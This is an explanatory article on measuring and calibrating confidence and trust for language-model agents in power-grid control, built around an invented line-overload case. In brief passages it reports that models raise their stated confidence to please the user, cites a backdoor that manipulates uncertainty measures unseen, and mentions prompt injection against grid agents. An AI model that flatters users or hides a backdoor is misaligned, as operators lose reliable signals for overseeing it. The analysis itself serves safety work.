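# Calibrated uncertainty and trust estimates for language-model agents in critical infrastructure

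## What the agent decides, and what uncertainty and trust mean here

Uncertainty estimation for a language-model agent means assigning each of its decisions a probability of being correct. A language model is a program that learns to predict text. An agent here is a language model that plans, calls software tools, reads the results and acts over several steps. In critical infrastructure such as power grids and water plants, a wrong decision can damage equipment or cut off supply, so the probability is useful only if someone has tested it against outcomes. A trust estimate describes how often each sensor, tool or other agent that supplies the agent's information has been right before. Engineers can use both estimates to decide when an agent may act alone, when it must ask a person, and when it must hand the decision over.

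Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, surveyed 120 papers and found almost no work on agents before 2024. Most of the older methods score one answer to one question, and claims about how they apply to a power grid are often inferences that no experiment has tested.

### The layers of a cyber-physical system

A cyber-physical system combines computers, networks and physical equipment, so software decisions change the physical state. The hardware and software that monitor and control the equipment are called operational technology. Engineers usually arrange it in layers according to the Purdue Model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, describes the levels. Level 0 contains sensors and actuators,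 and level 1 contains local controllers that each regulate a single process automatically. Level 2 contains the supervisory systems and operator screens for a process or line, level 3 supervises a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Firewalls and controlled connections separate the levels. Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues, in *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, note that this separation helps defence but also makes such systems rigid and hard to modify.

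The layers of a power grid also work at different speeds, because long-distance links are too slow and unreliable for most fast control from a central point (Dagle and Schoenwald, 2021, *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development*). The devices that clear a damaging fault current therefore rely almost entirely on local measurements, and local controls typically respond in less than a second. Each generator's governor raises output when the grid's frequency falls and lowers it when the frequency rises, in a fixed proportion, so that many machines share the adjustment. A control centre gathers frequency errors and the flows between neighbouring areas about every four seconds and adjusts selected generators. Re-dispatch, in which operators supervise a change in the generation plan to cover present and possible future disturbances, is slower still. After a large upset, central frequency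 regulation or operator action often takes tens of minutes, according to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012). Pérez-Arriaga's lecture notes, *Power system operation & management* (2010), put the expansion of the grid and the planning of its operation before operation itself, with protection and control at the fast end.

Researchers propose language-model agents mostly for slower decisions. CISA places predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the operational network. Research prototypes come closer to the control room. The agents in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) run established simulation software for planning and operation-support studies, and *GridMind* (2025) is an early multi-agent prototype for similar analysis. The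 system in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) needs the operator's approval for actions with side effects. Other kinds of machine learning already advise operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes tools that offer real-time recommendations.

In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) review some exceptions that embed language models in closed control loops. Under their own, stricter design rule, the model interprets the request and selects tools, a trusted solver computes the numbers, and a separate check determines which results reach the operator. They adopt this rule because a language model writes right and wrong numbers with the same confidence and in the same format, so an operator cannot tell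 them apart without running the solver again.

Even when a solver does the calculation, the agent still chooses which study to run, which inputs to use, and what to recommend afterwards. Lin and colleagues point out that a plausible but wrong input to a tool can produce a result that looks valid. A power-flow calculation for the wrong line is a poor basis for action, even if the calculation itself is flawless. A confidence value has to cover the agent's choices as well as the arithmetic.

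### An invented case: the overloaded line

An invented case makes the decision concrete. A transmission line has tripped, which means that its protection has disconnected it, and its power now flows over neighbouring lines. A second line stands at 112% of its rating, the load it may carry continuously. The excess current heats the conductor and makes it sag. If the second line trips too, its power moves onto other lines, which may overload in turn. The control room has ten minutes to act, and an agent with access to measurements, a power-flow solver and the outage schedule must choose among four options:

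- **A:** change generator output, so that less power needs to cross the overloaded line.
- **B:** reconfigure a substation, opening and closing breakers so that power takes another path.
- **C:** disconnect some customers.
- **D:** none of these.

We must define "correct" before we can attach a probability to it. Suppose engineers review the event afterwards with complete records. The correct option is the least harmful one of A, B and C that would have brought the line below 100% within ten minutes without overloading anything else. If none of the three would have done so, or if the 112% reading was false and the line needed no relief, the correct option is D. Other definitions are possible. Lin and colleagues warn that a step's success may depend on later events, and that the choice of label determines what the resulting probability describes.

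The options also differ in how fully operators can undo a mistake. They can usually reverse a generator change at some cost. They can switch the substation back unless another line has since tripped. They can reconnect the customers but cannot undo the hours without power. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates actions that gather information, which lower uncertainty, from actions that change the state of the world, which raise commitment and risk. An uncertain agent should therefore gather more information before it changes anything.

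Extra studies take time. If the agent spends eight of the ten minutes on them, the generators may no longer be able to change their output fast enough, and option A, which was correct at the start, would no longer work. The probability that an option will work therefore depends on when someone carries it out. A confidence value computed at minute one can be out of date by minute eight even if no measurement has changed.

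Severe events are also rare, which leaves little data on failures. By a standard statistical rule, after *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Mylonas and colleagues recorded no breach of their safety rules in 1,416 benchmark runs, which supports a compliance rate of at least about 99.8%, as they report. By the same rule, a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Those runs would also have to resemble real emergencies, and no utility can stage thousands of double line outages on a live grid. Simulation can supply enough runs, but the claim then also depends on how closely the simulator matches the grid. The grid also changes over time, and CISA lists model drift, the loss of accuracy when incoming data depart from the training data, among the risks in operational technology.

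Attackers may also falsify measurements, tamper with the model or its software, or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the model reads. Rodiles Delgado and colleagues observe that operational technology is becoming more connected, which exposes systems whose designers never expected such threats. Probabilities based on accidental errors don't carry over to deliberate attacks. If a sensor has erred by accident once in 1,000 readings, that rate doesn't predict how likely a reading is to be false when an attacker chooses the moment, because the attacker would probably choose the ten minutes when the reading matters most.

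### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that its decision is correct. Confidence is *calibrated* when, for every value the system uses, that value matches the observed frequency of correct decisions. For example, nine in ten decisions given a confidence of 0.9 are correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*. Statisticians used this definition to judge forecasters before modern machine learning existed. Calibration describes a collection of decisions, so one wrong decision at 0.9 does not show that a system is miscalibrated.

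Calibrated estimates can still fail to show operators which recommendations to distrust. Suppose that an agent has made 1,000 recommendations in line overloads and that 900 were correct. A forecaster who gives every recommendation the base rate, a 0.9 probability of being correct, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help operators find the 100 errors. Another calibrated forecaster gives 0.98 to 800 of the recommendations, of which 784 are correct, and 0.58 to the other 200, of which 116 are correct. Operators who check only those 200 will examine 84 of the 100 errors.

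The two forecasters differ in *discrimination*, the degree to which confidence ranks correct decisions above wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while the other scores about 0.86.

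Discrimination without calibration is also dangerous. If the same 1,000 recommendations had scores of 0.999 instead of 0.98 and 0.95 instead of 0.58, their ranking would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.86. But a control room that lets the agent act above 0.9 would now accept all 1,000, including the 100 errors. Ranking is enough for sorting cases for review, but a rule with a fixed threshold also needs calibrated scores.

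Tests by Oh and colleagues show that an agent can have a high success rate and still be poor at identifying its failures. They tested confidence measures on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with the models GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded in 96.5% of the telecom tasks, so a forecaster who always said 0.965 would have been calibrated on that set. But the model's own stated confidence separated successes from failures with an AUROC of only 0.58, and the figure ranged from 0.52 to 0.69 across the four combinations of model and task. These figures should not be carried over to grid control, which is very different from customer service, or to the newer models that have since replaced these two.

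Calibration also holds only for cases like those used to test it. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on data from adults that states 95% confidence in a child's diagnosis, a figure that may mean little. Confidence values that matched outcomes during mild summer overloads could likewise be unreliable during an ice storm.

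### Kinds of uncertainty

A confidence of 0.6 can result from two kinds of uncertainty, which the number alone does not distinguish. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the task itself, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more information could remove. In the overload case, uncertainty about demand over the next ten minutes is aleatoric, because demand will fluctuate whatever the agent reads. Whether a particular generator is available is an epistemic question that one telephone call can settle. An ambiguous instruction, such as "avoid disconnections where practical", also creates aleatoric uncertainty, although here the remedy is to ask the person who gave it.

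Information theory gives an exact way to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Many models may be consistent with the available data, each assigning its own probabilities to the options. The entropy of their averaged forecast, a measure of how spread out it is, equals the average entropy of the individual forecasts (the aleatoric part) plus a term for how much the models differ from one another (the epistemic part). If every model gives A and B a probability of one half each, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If half of the models are certain of A and the other half are certain of B, the averaged forecast and the total are the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The two situations call for different actions, but the averaged forecast alone cannot distinguish them.

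This calculation is awkward to apply to language models because, as Lin and colleagues explain, an operator normally runs a single trained model. Without other models to compare, the epistemic term is zero by construction, and the formula counts the model's ignorance as noise. Researchers use substitutes for the missing models, such as several lightly modified copies of the original, but the split between epistemic uncertainty and noise then depends on the choice of substitute.

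The kinds of uncertainty also overlap. Zhang and colleagues, who call the inherent kind "ontological", observe that inherent randomness limits how much anyone can learn in advance, and that it becomes a gap in knowledge once the event has happened and nobody has recorded it well. For example, the time of a fault is a matter of chance until the first line trips, after which it is a fact that an operator with a missing log doesn't know. Sensor noise also has features of both kinds, because it is random to the agent when it takes a reading, but a repeated reading or a second instrument may reduce it.

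Agents face sources of error that a model answering a single question does not. Tools may return stale, partial or contradictory results, and the agent's own probabilities are a poor guide to how far it should believe them. Oh and colleagues scored how predictable a simulated user's messages were to an agent's model and to the model that wrote them, and found that the two distributions of scores differed markedly.

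Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If the agent misreads the name of the overloaded line at the start, it may run every later study correctly on the wrong line and give its final recommendation with high confidence. A score computed only at the end may come after a breaker has already opened.

When several agents work together, errors pass between them. A forecasting agent might report that demand will fall by 40 megawatts without saying how uncertain the forecast is, and a planning agent might then treat the figure as certain. Zhang and colleagues describe this loss of information when one agent summarises a case for the next, again in a medical system. Agreement among agents is also weak evidence that they are right. Lin and colleagues note that models with a shared training history may share a mistake, so three agents that all recommend B may provide little more evidence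 than one.

### Three meanings of trust

The word "trust" turns up in this literature for three separate things, and the remedies for each are different.

*Source trust* is the agent's own estimate, from past evidence, of how reliable a sensor, tool or other agent is. The agent may have high trust in the power-flow solver and lower trust in an outage schedule last updated yesterday. Oh and colleagues exclude unreliable and hostile sources from their formulation of agent uncertainty and suggest that settings with such sources may need an explicit account of trust and ignorance.

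*Operator reliance* is how far a human operator follows the agent's advice, which may be more or less than its accuracy warrants. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI can miss safety-critical information that the AI missed, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. False alarms also distract operators and add to their mental load. An operator who ignores good advice after a run of false alarms is relying on the agent too little, even if every number on the screen is calibrated.

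*Trustworthiness* is a property of the whole system, including its people and procedures, and it covers more than accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose framework Mylonas and colleagues draw on, lists validity, safety, security, resilience and accountability among the characteristics of trustworthy systems.

In the overload case, source trust, operator reliance and the trustworthiness of the whole system can diverge within a few minutes. Suppose that the current sensor on the second line has an excellent record and the agent rightly gives it high source trust. The agent recommends B with a calibrated confidence of 0.8. The operator has seen the agent succeed all week and approves B at once, without checking whether the breaker is under repair. The operator has relied on the agent more than the evidence justified, although neither the sensor nor the confidence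 value was at fault. Whether the system as a whole deserves trust then depends on what happens next, such as whether another safeguard blocks the switching command before the breaker moves.

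## Obtaining and calibrating a confidence value for one proposed action

In the overload case, "correct" means the best option, but engineers could also ask for the probability that a proposed action is feasible or safe. A feasible action is one that the equipment can complete within the ten minutes. A safe action also relieves the line without overloading anything else, and the best action is the least harmful of the safe ones. Every best action is safe and every safe action is feasible, so the probability cannot rise from feasible to safe to best. A proposal to reconfigure the substation might have a probability of 0.95 of being feasible, 0.85 of being safe and 0.60 of being best, and perfectly calibrated estimators could produce all three numbers.

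Control-room operators who want to block damaging commands need the probability that an action is safe. Good records of past events can show whether an action was feasible and safe, but not whether it was best, because nobody observed what the rejected options would have done. Engineers have to simulate those options.

Researchers often settle for labels that a program can check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) studied function calls, which are structured text naming a software tool and the values to pass to it. It counted a call as correct when it matched a reference answer, and left out calls too malformed to run because they cannot change anything. *Last Step Matters* (2026) instead used prompts requesting, at each tool call, the probability that continuing along the current path would lead to the correct final answer. A correct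 call can be part of a plan that will fail, so a confidence of 0.7 means different things in the two experiments. Feasibility ratings can also mislead. Lin and colleagues describe work in which models rated plans as highly feasible despite lacking the information to carry them out.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Let *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ be the probabilities of the tokens in a proposed action, each computed from the text before it. The probability of the whole action, as a string of text, is their product:

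P(action) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Researchers usually work with the negative logarithm of this product, −Σ log *p*ᵢ, which grows as the product shrinks. Common alternatives are the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which averages the logarithms, and the lowest single token probability.

The choice of how to combine token probabilities makes a large difference. Suppose a switching command has 20 tokens. Eighteen of them have a probability of 0.999, the token for the breaker number has 0.7, and the token for the busbar has 0.8. The product is 0.55, the lowest value is 0.7, and the geometric mean is 0.97. The geometric mean is so high because it averages the two uncertain tokens with 18 tokens of punctuation and fixed syntax.

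All of these scores need only a single run, but they require token probabilities, which Oh and colleagues note most frontier models do not consistently provide. The scores measure how likely the model is to write a certain text, and a likely text can describe a bad action. If the model can word a good action in five ways, each wording gets only part of the probability.

Ye and colleagues tested the scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of mostly Python function calls, with eight open models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. Some requests came with a single function, while others needed several calls and included irrelevant functions. On all solvable tasks combined, the product had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the lowest probability and 0.71 for the average. A score based only on the length of the call reached 0.61. This matters because, as Lin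 and colleagues explain, longer outputs have lower products, so a product can look informative merely because longer answers are more often wrong.

The methods ranked differently when Ye and colleagues measured calibration instead. On the same calls, the average was overconfident, since token probabilities averaged 0.97 but fewer than 90% of the calls were correct. The product was mostly underconfident, and the lowest probability came closest to the observed accuracy. They then excluded tokens that the syntax requires and kept only those that decide something, such as the function's name and the values passed to it. The product's calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.091, but its AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, which was not a statistically significant gain.

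Ye and colleagues also included 240 requests that the available function could not satisfy, so the correct response was to make no call. Depending on the model, 37 to 215 of these requests still produced one. The overload case poses the same problem when option D is correct. When they mixed these unwarranted calls with the others, the product of the token probabilities separated right from wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.78, so token probabilities give some warning that an action should not be taken.

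Engineers can remove the effects of wording and length by making the model answer with a single token. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did this for content moderation by having models print one digit that stood for yes, no, insufficient evidence or an unclear policy. An agent in the overload case could print A, B, C or D, and the probabilities of the four letters would form a distribution over the options. Engineers would still need to test that distribution against outcomes.

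### Agreement among repeated samples

Without token probabilities, engineers can run the model several times with some randomness and count how often it proposes the same action. With *k* samples, the confidence in action *a* is

*c*(*a*) = (number of samples equivalent to *a*) / *k*

This method needs only the model's text but takes *k* times as much compute as a single run. The estimate is also coarse when *k* is small. With ten samples, it can only be a multiple of 0.1, and even if all ten agree, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a different proposal is about 26%.

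More samples narrow that limit, but they cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, which addresses maritime, energy and industrial users, distinguishes the consistency of a model's answers from the reliability of its knowledge. Its example is a "pig" stuck in a pipe. In the oil and gas industry a pig is an inspection device, but a general-purpose model may take it for an animal, and could do so in every sample.

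*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Researchers put two answers in the same group if each one entails the other, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, and then compute

*H* = −Σ P(*g*) log₂ P(*g*),

where P(*g*) is the share of group *g* and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose that six of ten samples recommend option B, three recommend A and one recommends C. The entropy is 1.30 bits. If the six recommendations of B had six different wordings and a program counted each as a separate answer, the entropy would rise to 2.85 bits although the advice had not changed.

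Engineers have to use past cases to convert an entropy into a probability of being correct. The entropy may also be too low. Ten samples have about a 70% chance of missing an action that the model proposes one time in thirty, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* reports that common approximations underestimate semantic entropy. The same paper describes a method that does produce a probability, by turning the groups into the options of a multiple-choice question and reading the model's probability for each option.

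Grouping actions is harder than grouping sentences by meaning, because two actions are equivalent if they have the same consequences, which depend on the state of the grid. Suppose that four of ten samples propose opening breaker 12 and then closing breaker 7, three propose the same operations in the opposite order, and three propose raising a generator's output. Both switching orders end with the same breaker positions and power flows. The leading proposal has an agreement of 0.4 if engineers compare the texts and 0.7 if they compare the final breaker positions. But if opening breaker 12 first would briefly cut off customers, the two orders are not equivalent and 0.4 is the better figure. Engineers could check this by calculating the power flow for each intermediate state, but not by using a model trained to compare sentences.

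Lin and colleagues point out that the same call may produce a different result after the environment changes, and that two different database queries may return the same data.

In experiments with simulated tools, the rule for grouping function calls as equivalent had a modest effect. Ye and colleagues found that grouping calls by textual entailment worked worse than requiring identical text. Comparing the calls' parsed structure, ignoring argument order, worked better than requiring identical text on eight of ten sets of tasks. Ignoring order is suitable for the arguments of a single call but would be dangerous if someone extended it to a sequence of switching steps.

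*GraphACM* (2026) predicts an agent's success from agreement among repeated runs. Its average AUROC was 0.811 when actions needed the same name and arguments to count as matching, and 0.794 when they needed only the same name. Comparing arguments helped in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where 41% to 60% of the steps were "go to" commands that differed only in their destination. Matching by name alone did slightly better in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where the agents used 173 to 227 different functions. A switching agent is probably closer to the household case, because "open breaker" doesn't identify the action without the breaker's number.

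Repeated sampling may not justify the extra computation for tool calls. In tests by Ye and colleagues, semantic entropy over ten samples reached an AUROC of 0.72 when samples were grouped by identical text and 0.74 when they were grouped by parsed structure, so it had no clear advantage over the product of token probabilities from one run. The models were so consistent that their samples mostly repeated the same mistakes, forming 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for factual questions. With more randomness or 30 samples, semantic entropy matched the product on solvable tasks, but not on requests that called for no action.

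### Stated confidence

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes the least compute, since it adds only a few tokens, and it works through any text interface. *Last Step Matters* compares requesting the number in the last field of the tool call, in a tagged line before the call, and in a separate question after each step. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own proposal and reads the probability it assigns to the word "True", so it also needs access to token probabilities. In tests by Ye and colleagues, its AUROC on the combined tasks was 0.68, lower than that of the product, average or minimum of the token probabilities.

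Stated confidence is usually too high. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four answers to a multiple-choice question. Only one answer could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. Instead, the totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer and from about 198% to 315% when the model did, depending on how the experimenters elicited the confidence. Similarly, an agent might assign 90% to A, 80% to B, 40% to C and 30% to D, for a total of 240%. Dividing each value by the total makes them add up to 100% and turns the 90% into 37.5%, but it doesn't ensure that the agent is right in 37.5% of such cases.

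Bachar and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning inflated confidence and harmed calibration in content moderation, so they excluded measures drawn from the reasoning text from their results. Oh and colleagues argue that stated confidence becomes less reliable as an agent's record of messages and noisy tool results grows. Lin and colleagues describe evidence that models adapt their stated confidence to what the other party seems to prefer. An operator who asks "You are sure about B, aren't you?" may therefore get a higher number without any new measurement.

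### Internal states and ensembles

A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates correctness from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. The simplest kind has the form

*c* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is a list of activations, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Engineers fit the weights *w* and *b* to past actions that they have labelled as correct or incorrect. A probe adds almost no computation to a run, but it requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models seldom grant. Updating the model changes the activations, so engineers would have to retrain and retest the probe.

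*MICE for CATs* (2025) applies this idea to tool calls. The method decodes a provisional output from each intermediate layer and measures how similar it is to the final output. A trained classifier turns these similarities into a confidence value. With Llama 3 models on a simulated tool-calling dataset, the method matched or beat the others on calibration error, and it also worked for tools that were not in its training data. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a probe to decide whether a task needs a tool. On 2,250 tasks with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, at one setting the probe achieved higher accuracy with fewer tool calls than a rule based on stated confidence. Many of the stated confidence scores were tied, so changing the rule's threshold sometimes had no effect.

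These results don't show that a probe trained on factual questions would recognise a bad switching order. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether such probes carry over to actions in long tool-use tasks. DNV cites research in which attackers used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model, to manipulate uncertainty measures without affecting the main outputs, so engineers who tested only the agent's decisions would miss the attack.

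An *ensemble* consists of several differently trained models. With *M* models, the confidence in action *a* is the average

*p̄*(*a*) = (1/*M*) Σ *p*ₘ(*a*),

and the spread among the models estimates epistemic uncertainty. Even when researchers save on training by using lightly modified copies of one model, every decision takes several runs. Lin and colleagues point out that differences among model weights do not capture uncertainty from tools or the environment. If every member of an ensemble receives the same false reading of 112%, all of them may agree to relieve a line that needs no relief.

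Engineers can also combine several signals. Bachar and colleagues used token probabilities, stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" codes in a regression that predicted whether the model's answer was correct. Across several models, the combination gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than any single estimator they compared. A utility could build the same kind of predictor, but would need hundreds of its own reviewed proposals, since features that predict errors in moderation may not predict them in switching.

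### Confidence in a tool call and in the final answer

An agent that decides to run a power-flow study and then recommends option B has made two decisions. The first is correct if the study was necessary, and the second if B was the right option. The agent's confidence in each can err in opposite directions. Suppose it is 60% confident that a study is needed in cases where one is needed 80% of the time, and 95% confident in recommendations that are correct 80% of the time. It is underconfident about needing the study and overconfident about its recommendations. Lowering both values would reduce the overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence. The mistakes also have different consequences, since an unnecessary study takes a minute and an unsupported recommendation may overload another line. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the two values separately and setting a separate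 threshold for each.

The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the survey suggests. The survey attributes the result about opposite directions to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments measured only the confidence that a model stated in its final answer. In those experiments, the direction depended on the type of tool.

Xuan and colleagues tested the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without tools, with tools it was instructed to use, and with tools after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. They then averaged the model's stated confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three conditions. For factual questions, where the tool was web search, the average rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after reinforcement learning. For problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, where the tool was a code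 interpreter, it fell from 0.97 to 0.87.

The researchers attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error message, while a search returns something whether or not it is relevant. They group solvers with code interpreters, so a power-flow program should lower confidence and a search through maintenance notes should raise it, but they tested neither tool on a grid. A solver gives a warning if it fails to converge, but not if it runs properly on the wrong power line. Even with the interpreter lowering confidence, the model's average confidence on wrong answers was 0.87, which is still very high given that it solved only 18% of that competition's problems.

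The function-calling experiments give another reason to test each confidence value separately. Ye and colleagues obtained overconfident scores when they averaged the token probabilities for a set of calls, and underconfident scores when they multiplied them. The direction of the error therefore depends on the estimator as well as the decision, so an engineer cannot assume that an agent is overconfident in general. The measurements so far come from software calls, factual questions, mathematics, online moderation and simulated households, so a utility would have to test its own cases to learn whether its scores are too high or too low.

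### Measuring the quality of the numbers

Suppose that engineers have reviewed 1,000 of the agent's past proposals and divided them into three groups by confidence.

| Proposals | Mean confidence | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.95 | 85% | 0.10 |
| 350 | 0.80 | 72% | 0.08 |
| 250 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.00 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

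ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

For these proposals it is 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.068.

The average error is 6.8 percentage points, but the largest error is in the top confidence group, where it does the most harm. If the control room let the agent act whenever its confidence exceeded 0.9, the agent would act on all 400 proposals in that group. At a confidence of 0.95, the control room would expect 20 of them to be wrong, but 60 would be.

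ECE also depends on how engineers draw the groups. If 70% of the lowest group had been correct instead of 60%, that group would have been underconfident by 0.10 and the ECE would have risen to 0.093. With all 1,000 proposals in a single group, mean confidence would then have been 0.81 and accuracy 0.767, giving an ECE of only 0.043 because overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel. Lin and colleagues note that the number of groups can change which of two methods appears better. Ye and colleagues used a smoothed version of ECE that avoids abrupt changes at the boundaries between groups.

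Chance also affects the result. With 250 cases, an observed accuracy of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. The lowest group looks perfectly calibrated, but its true accuracy could be 55% or 65%.

The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for a wrong one:

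Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and a forecaster minimises the expected score by reporting the true probability. If every proposal in the example has its group's mean confidence, the score is 0.188. A forecaster who always gave the overall accuracy of 74.2% would score 0.191, so the agent's confidence values are barely more useful than the base rate. With perfect calibration within the three groups, the score would be 0.182.

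In its standard decomposition, the Brier score equals a calibration penalty (0.006 here), minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones (0.010), plus a term that depends only on the base rate (0.191). Recalibration can remove at most the penalty. Increasing the credit would require an estimator that better distinguishes right proposals from wrong ones.

AUROC measures only that distinction. When each correct proposal in the example is paired with each wrong one, the correct proposal has the higher confidence in 48% of pairs and the two are tied in 31%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.64. This is within the range of 0.47 to 0.66 that Oh and colleagues obtained when they used token-probability scores to predict whether whole customer-service tasks succeeded. Predicting the success of a whole task is harder than predicting whether one call is right.

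An AUROC measured on one kind of task may not hold for a mixture of tasks. Ye and colleagues explain that accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of the accuracies on its parts, but AUROC is not. An estimator can rank generator changes and switching orders well separately but badly together if it gives all switching orders lower scores than generator changes. A control room that plans to use one threshold for both should therefore compute AUROC on the two combined.

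A more direct test is to discard the least confident proposals and measure the accuracy of the rest. Ye and colleagues ranked calls by the uncertainty score restricted to meaningful tokens and withheld the most uncertain 30%. Accuracy on their most complicated tasks rose from 79% to 86%. That would be a substantial gain for a control room, but about one in seven of the remaining calls was still wrong.

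### Recalibration on held-out cases

Recalibration replaces each raw confidence with a success rate estimated from past cases. Engineers fit the conversion on *held-out* cases, which were not used to train the model, and keep a separate set for the final test. The usual methods work with the log-odds of the confidence *c*, *z* = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which are 0 when *c* is 0.5 and grow without limit as *c* approaches 1.

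*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by one number, *T*, so the new confidence is σ(*z*/*T*). With more than two options, it divides each option's raw score by *T* before converting the scores into probabilities. A *T* above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5. In the example, *T* = 1.7 reduces 0.95 to 0.85, which matches the observed rate in the top group. But it also reduces 0.80 to 0.69, slightly below the observed 0.72, and lowers 0.60, which was already correct, to 0.56. The ECE falls from 0.068 to about 0.020.

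*Platt scaling* computes σ(*az* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are adjustable. With *a* = 0.52 and *b* = 0.19, the three values become roughly 0.85, 0.71 and 0.60, and the ECE falls to about 0.003. Two adjustable numbers are enough here because the overconfidence grows steadily as confidence rises, but they would not be enough if, for instance, only the middle group were miscalibrated.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that higher raw confidence never means lower accuracy. It fits a step function that never decreases to the outcomes, and in this example would assign exactly 0.85, 0.72 and 0.60. Its ECE on these 1,000 proposals would be zero, but this is not evidence that it works, because the ECE is computed on the same outcomes used to fit it. It needs more cases than the other methods and can fit steps to chance variation.

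None of these conversions would help operators find more of the 258 wrong proposals. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the scores, as does Platt scaling when *a* is positive, so the AUROC remains 0.64. Isotonic regression can only merge neighbouring scores into ties. Recalibration does change how many proposals pass a fixed threshold. A control room that requires a confidence of 0.9 would have let the agent act alone on 400 of the 1,000 proposals using the uncorrected scores, but would let it act on none after recalibration, because no group then has a confidence above 0.85.

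Xuan and colleagues observed the same limit in search agents. For their smallest model on factual questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE only from 0.528 to 0.500 and left the AUROC at 0.600. But they fixed the temperature at 1.5 in advance, and a temperature fitted to held-out answers might have reduced the ECE further.

Training models to state better confidence values can also improve the ranking. One reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. With a stated confidence of 0, correct and wrong answers both earned 0 points, so a model lost little by giving up on hard questions and stating low confidence. The ECE fell to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. A revised reward, which always gave a correct answer at least 1 point and a wrong one at most 0, kept accuracy at 45.5%. It reduced the ECE only to 0.303, but raised the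 AUROC to 0.699. A low calibration error alone is therefore a poor reason to choose an agent.

A calibration correction holds only for cases like those used to fit it. A correction for single actions doesn't give the probability that a ten-action plan will succeed. Held-out cases can also be used to build a set of options that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, but this requires its own assumptions.

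### How many cases a rare failure requires

For actions that nobody can undo, a control room may want a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. The rule comes from the probability of seeing no failure in *n* cases when the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, which has to drop to 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

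A single failure doesn't rule out a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but it raises the number of cases required by more than half, to about 4,700.

All 3,000 cases must be ones in which the agent would have acted. If only 40% of its proposals exceed the threshold, engineers must review about 7,500 proposals to find them. A control room that had one suitable overload a week would need almost 58 years to collect 3,000.

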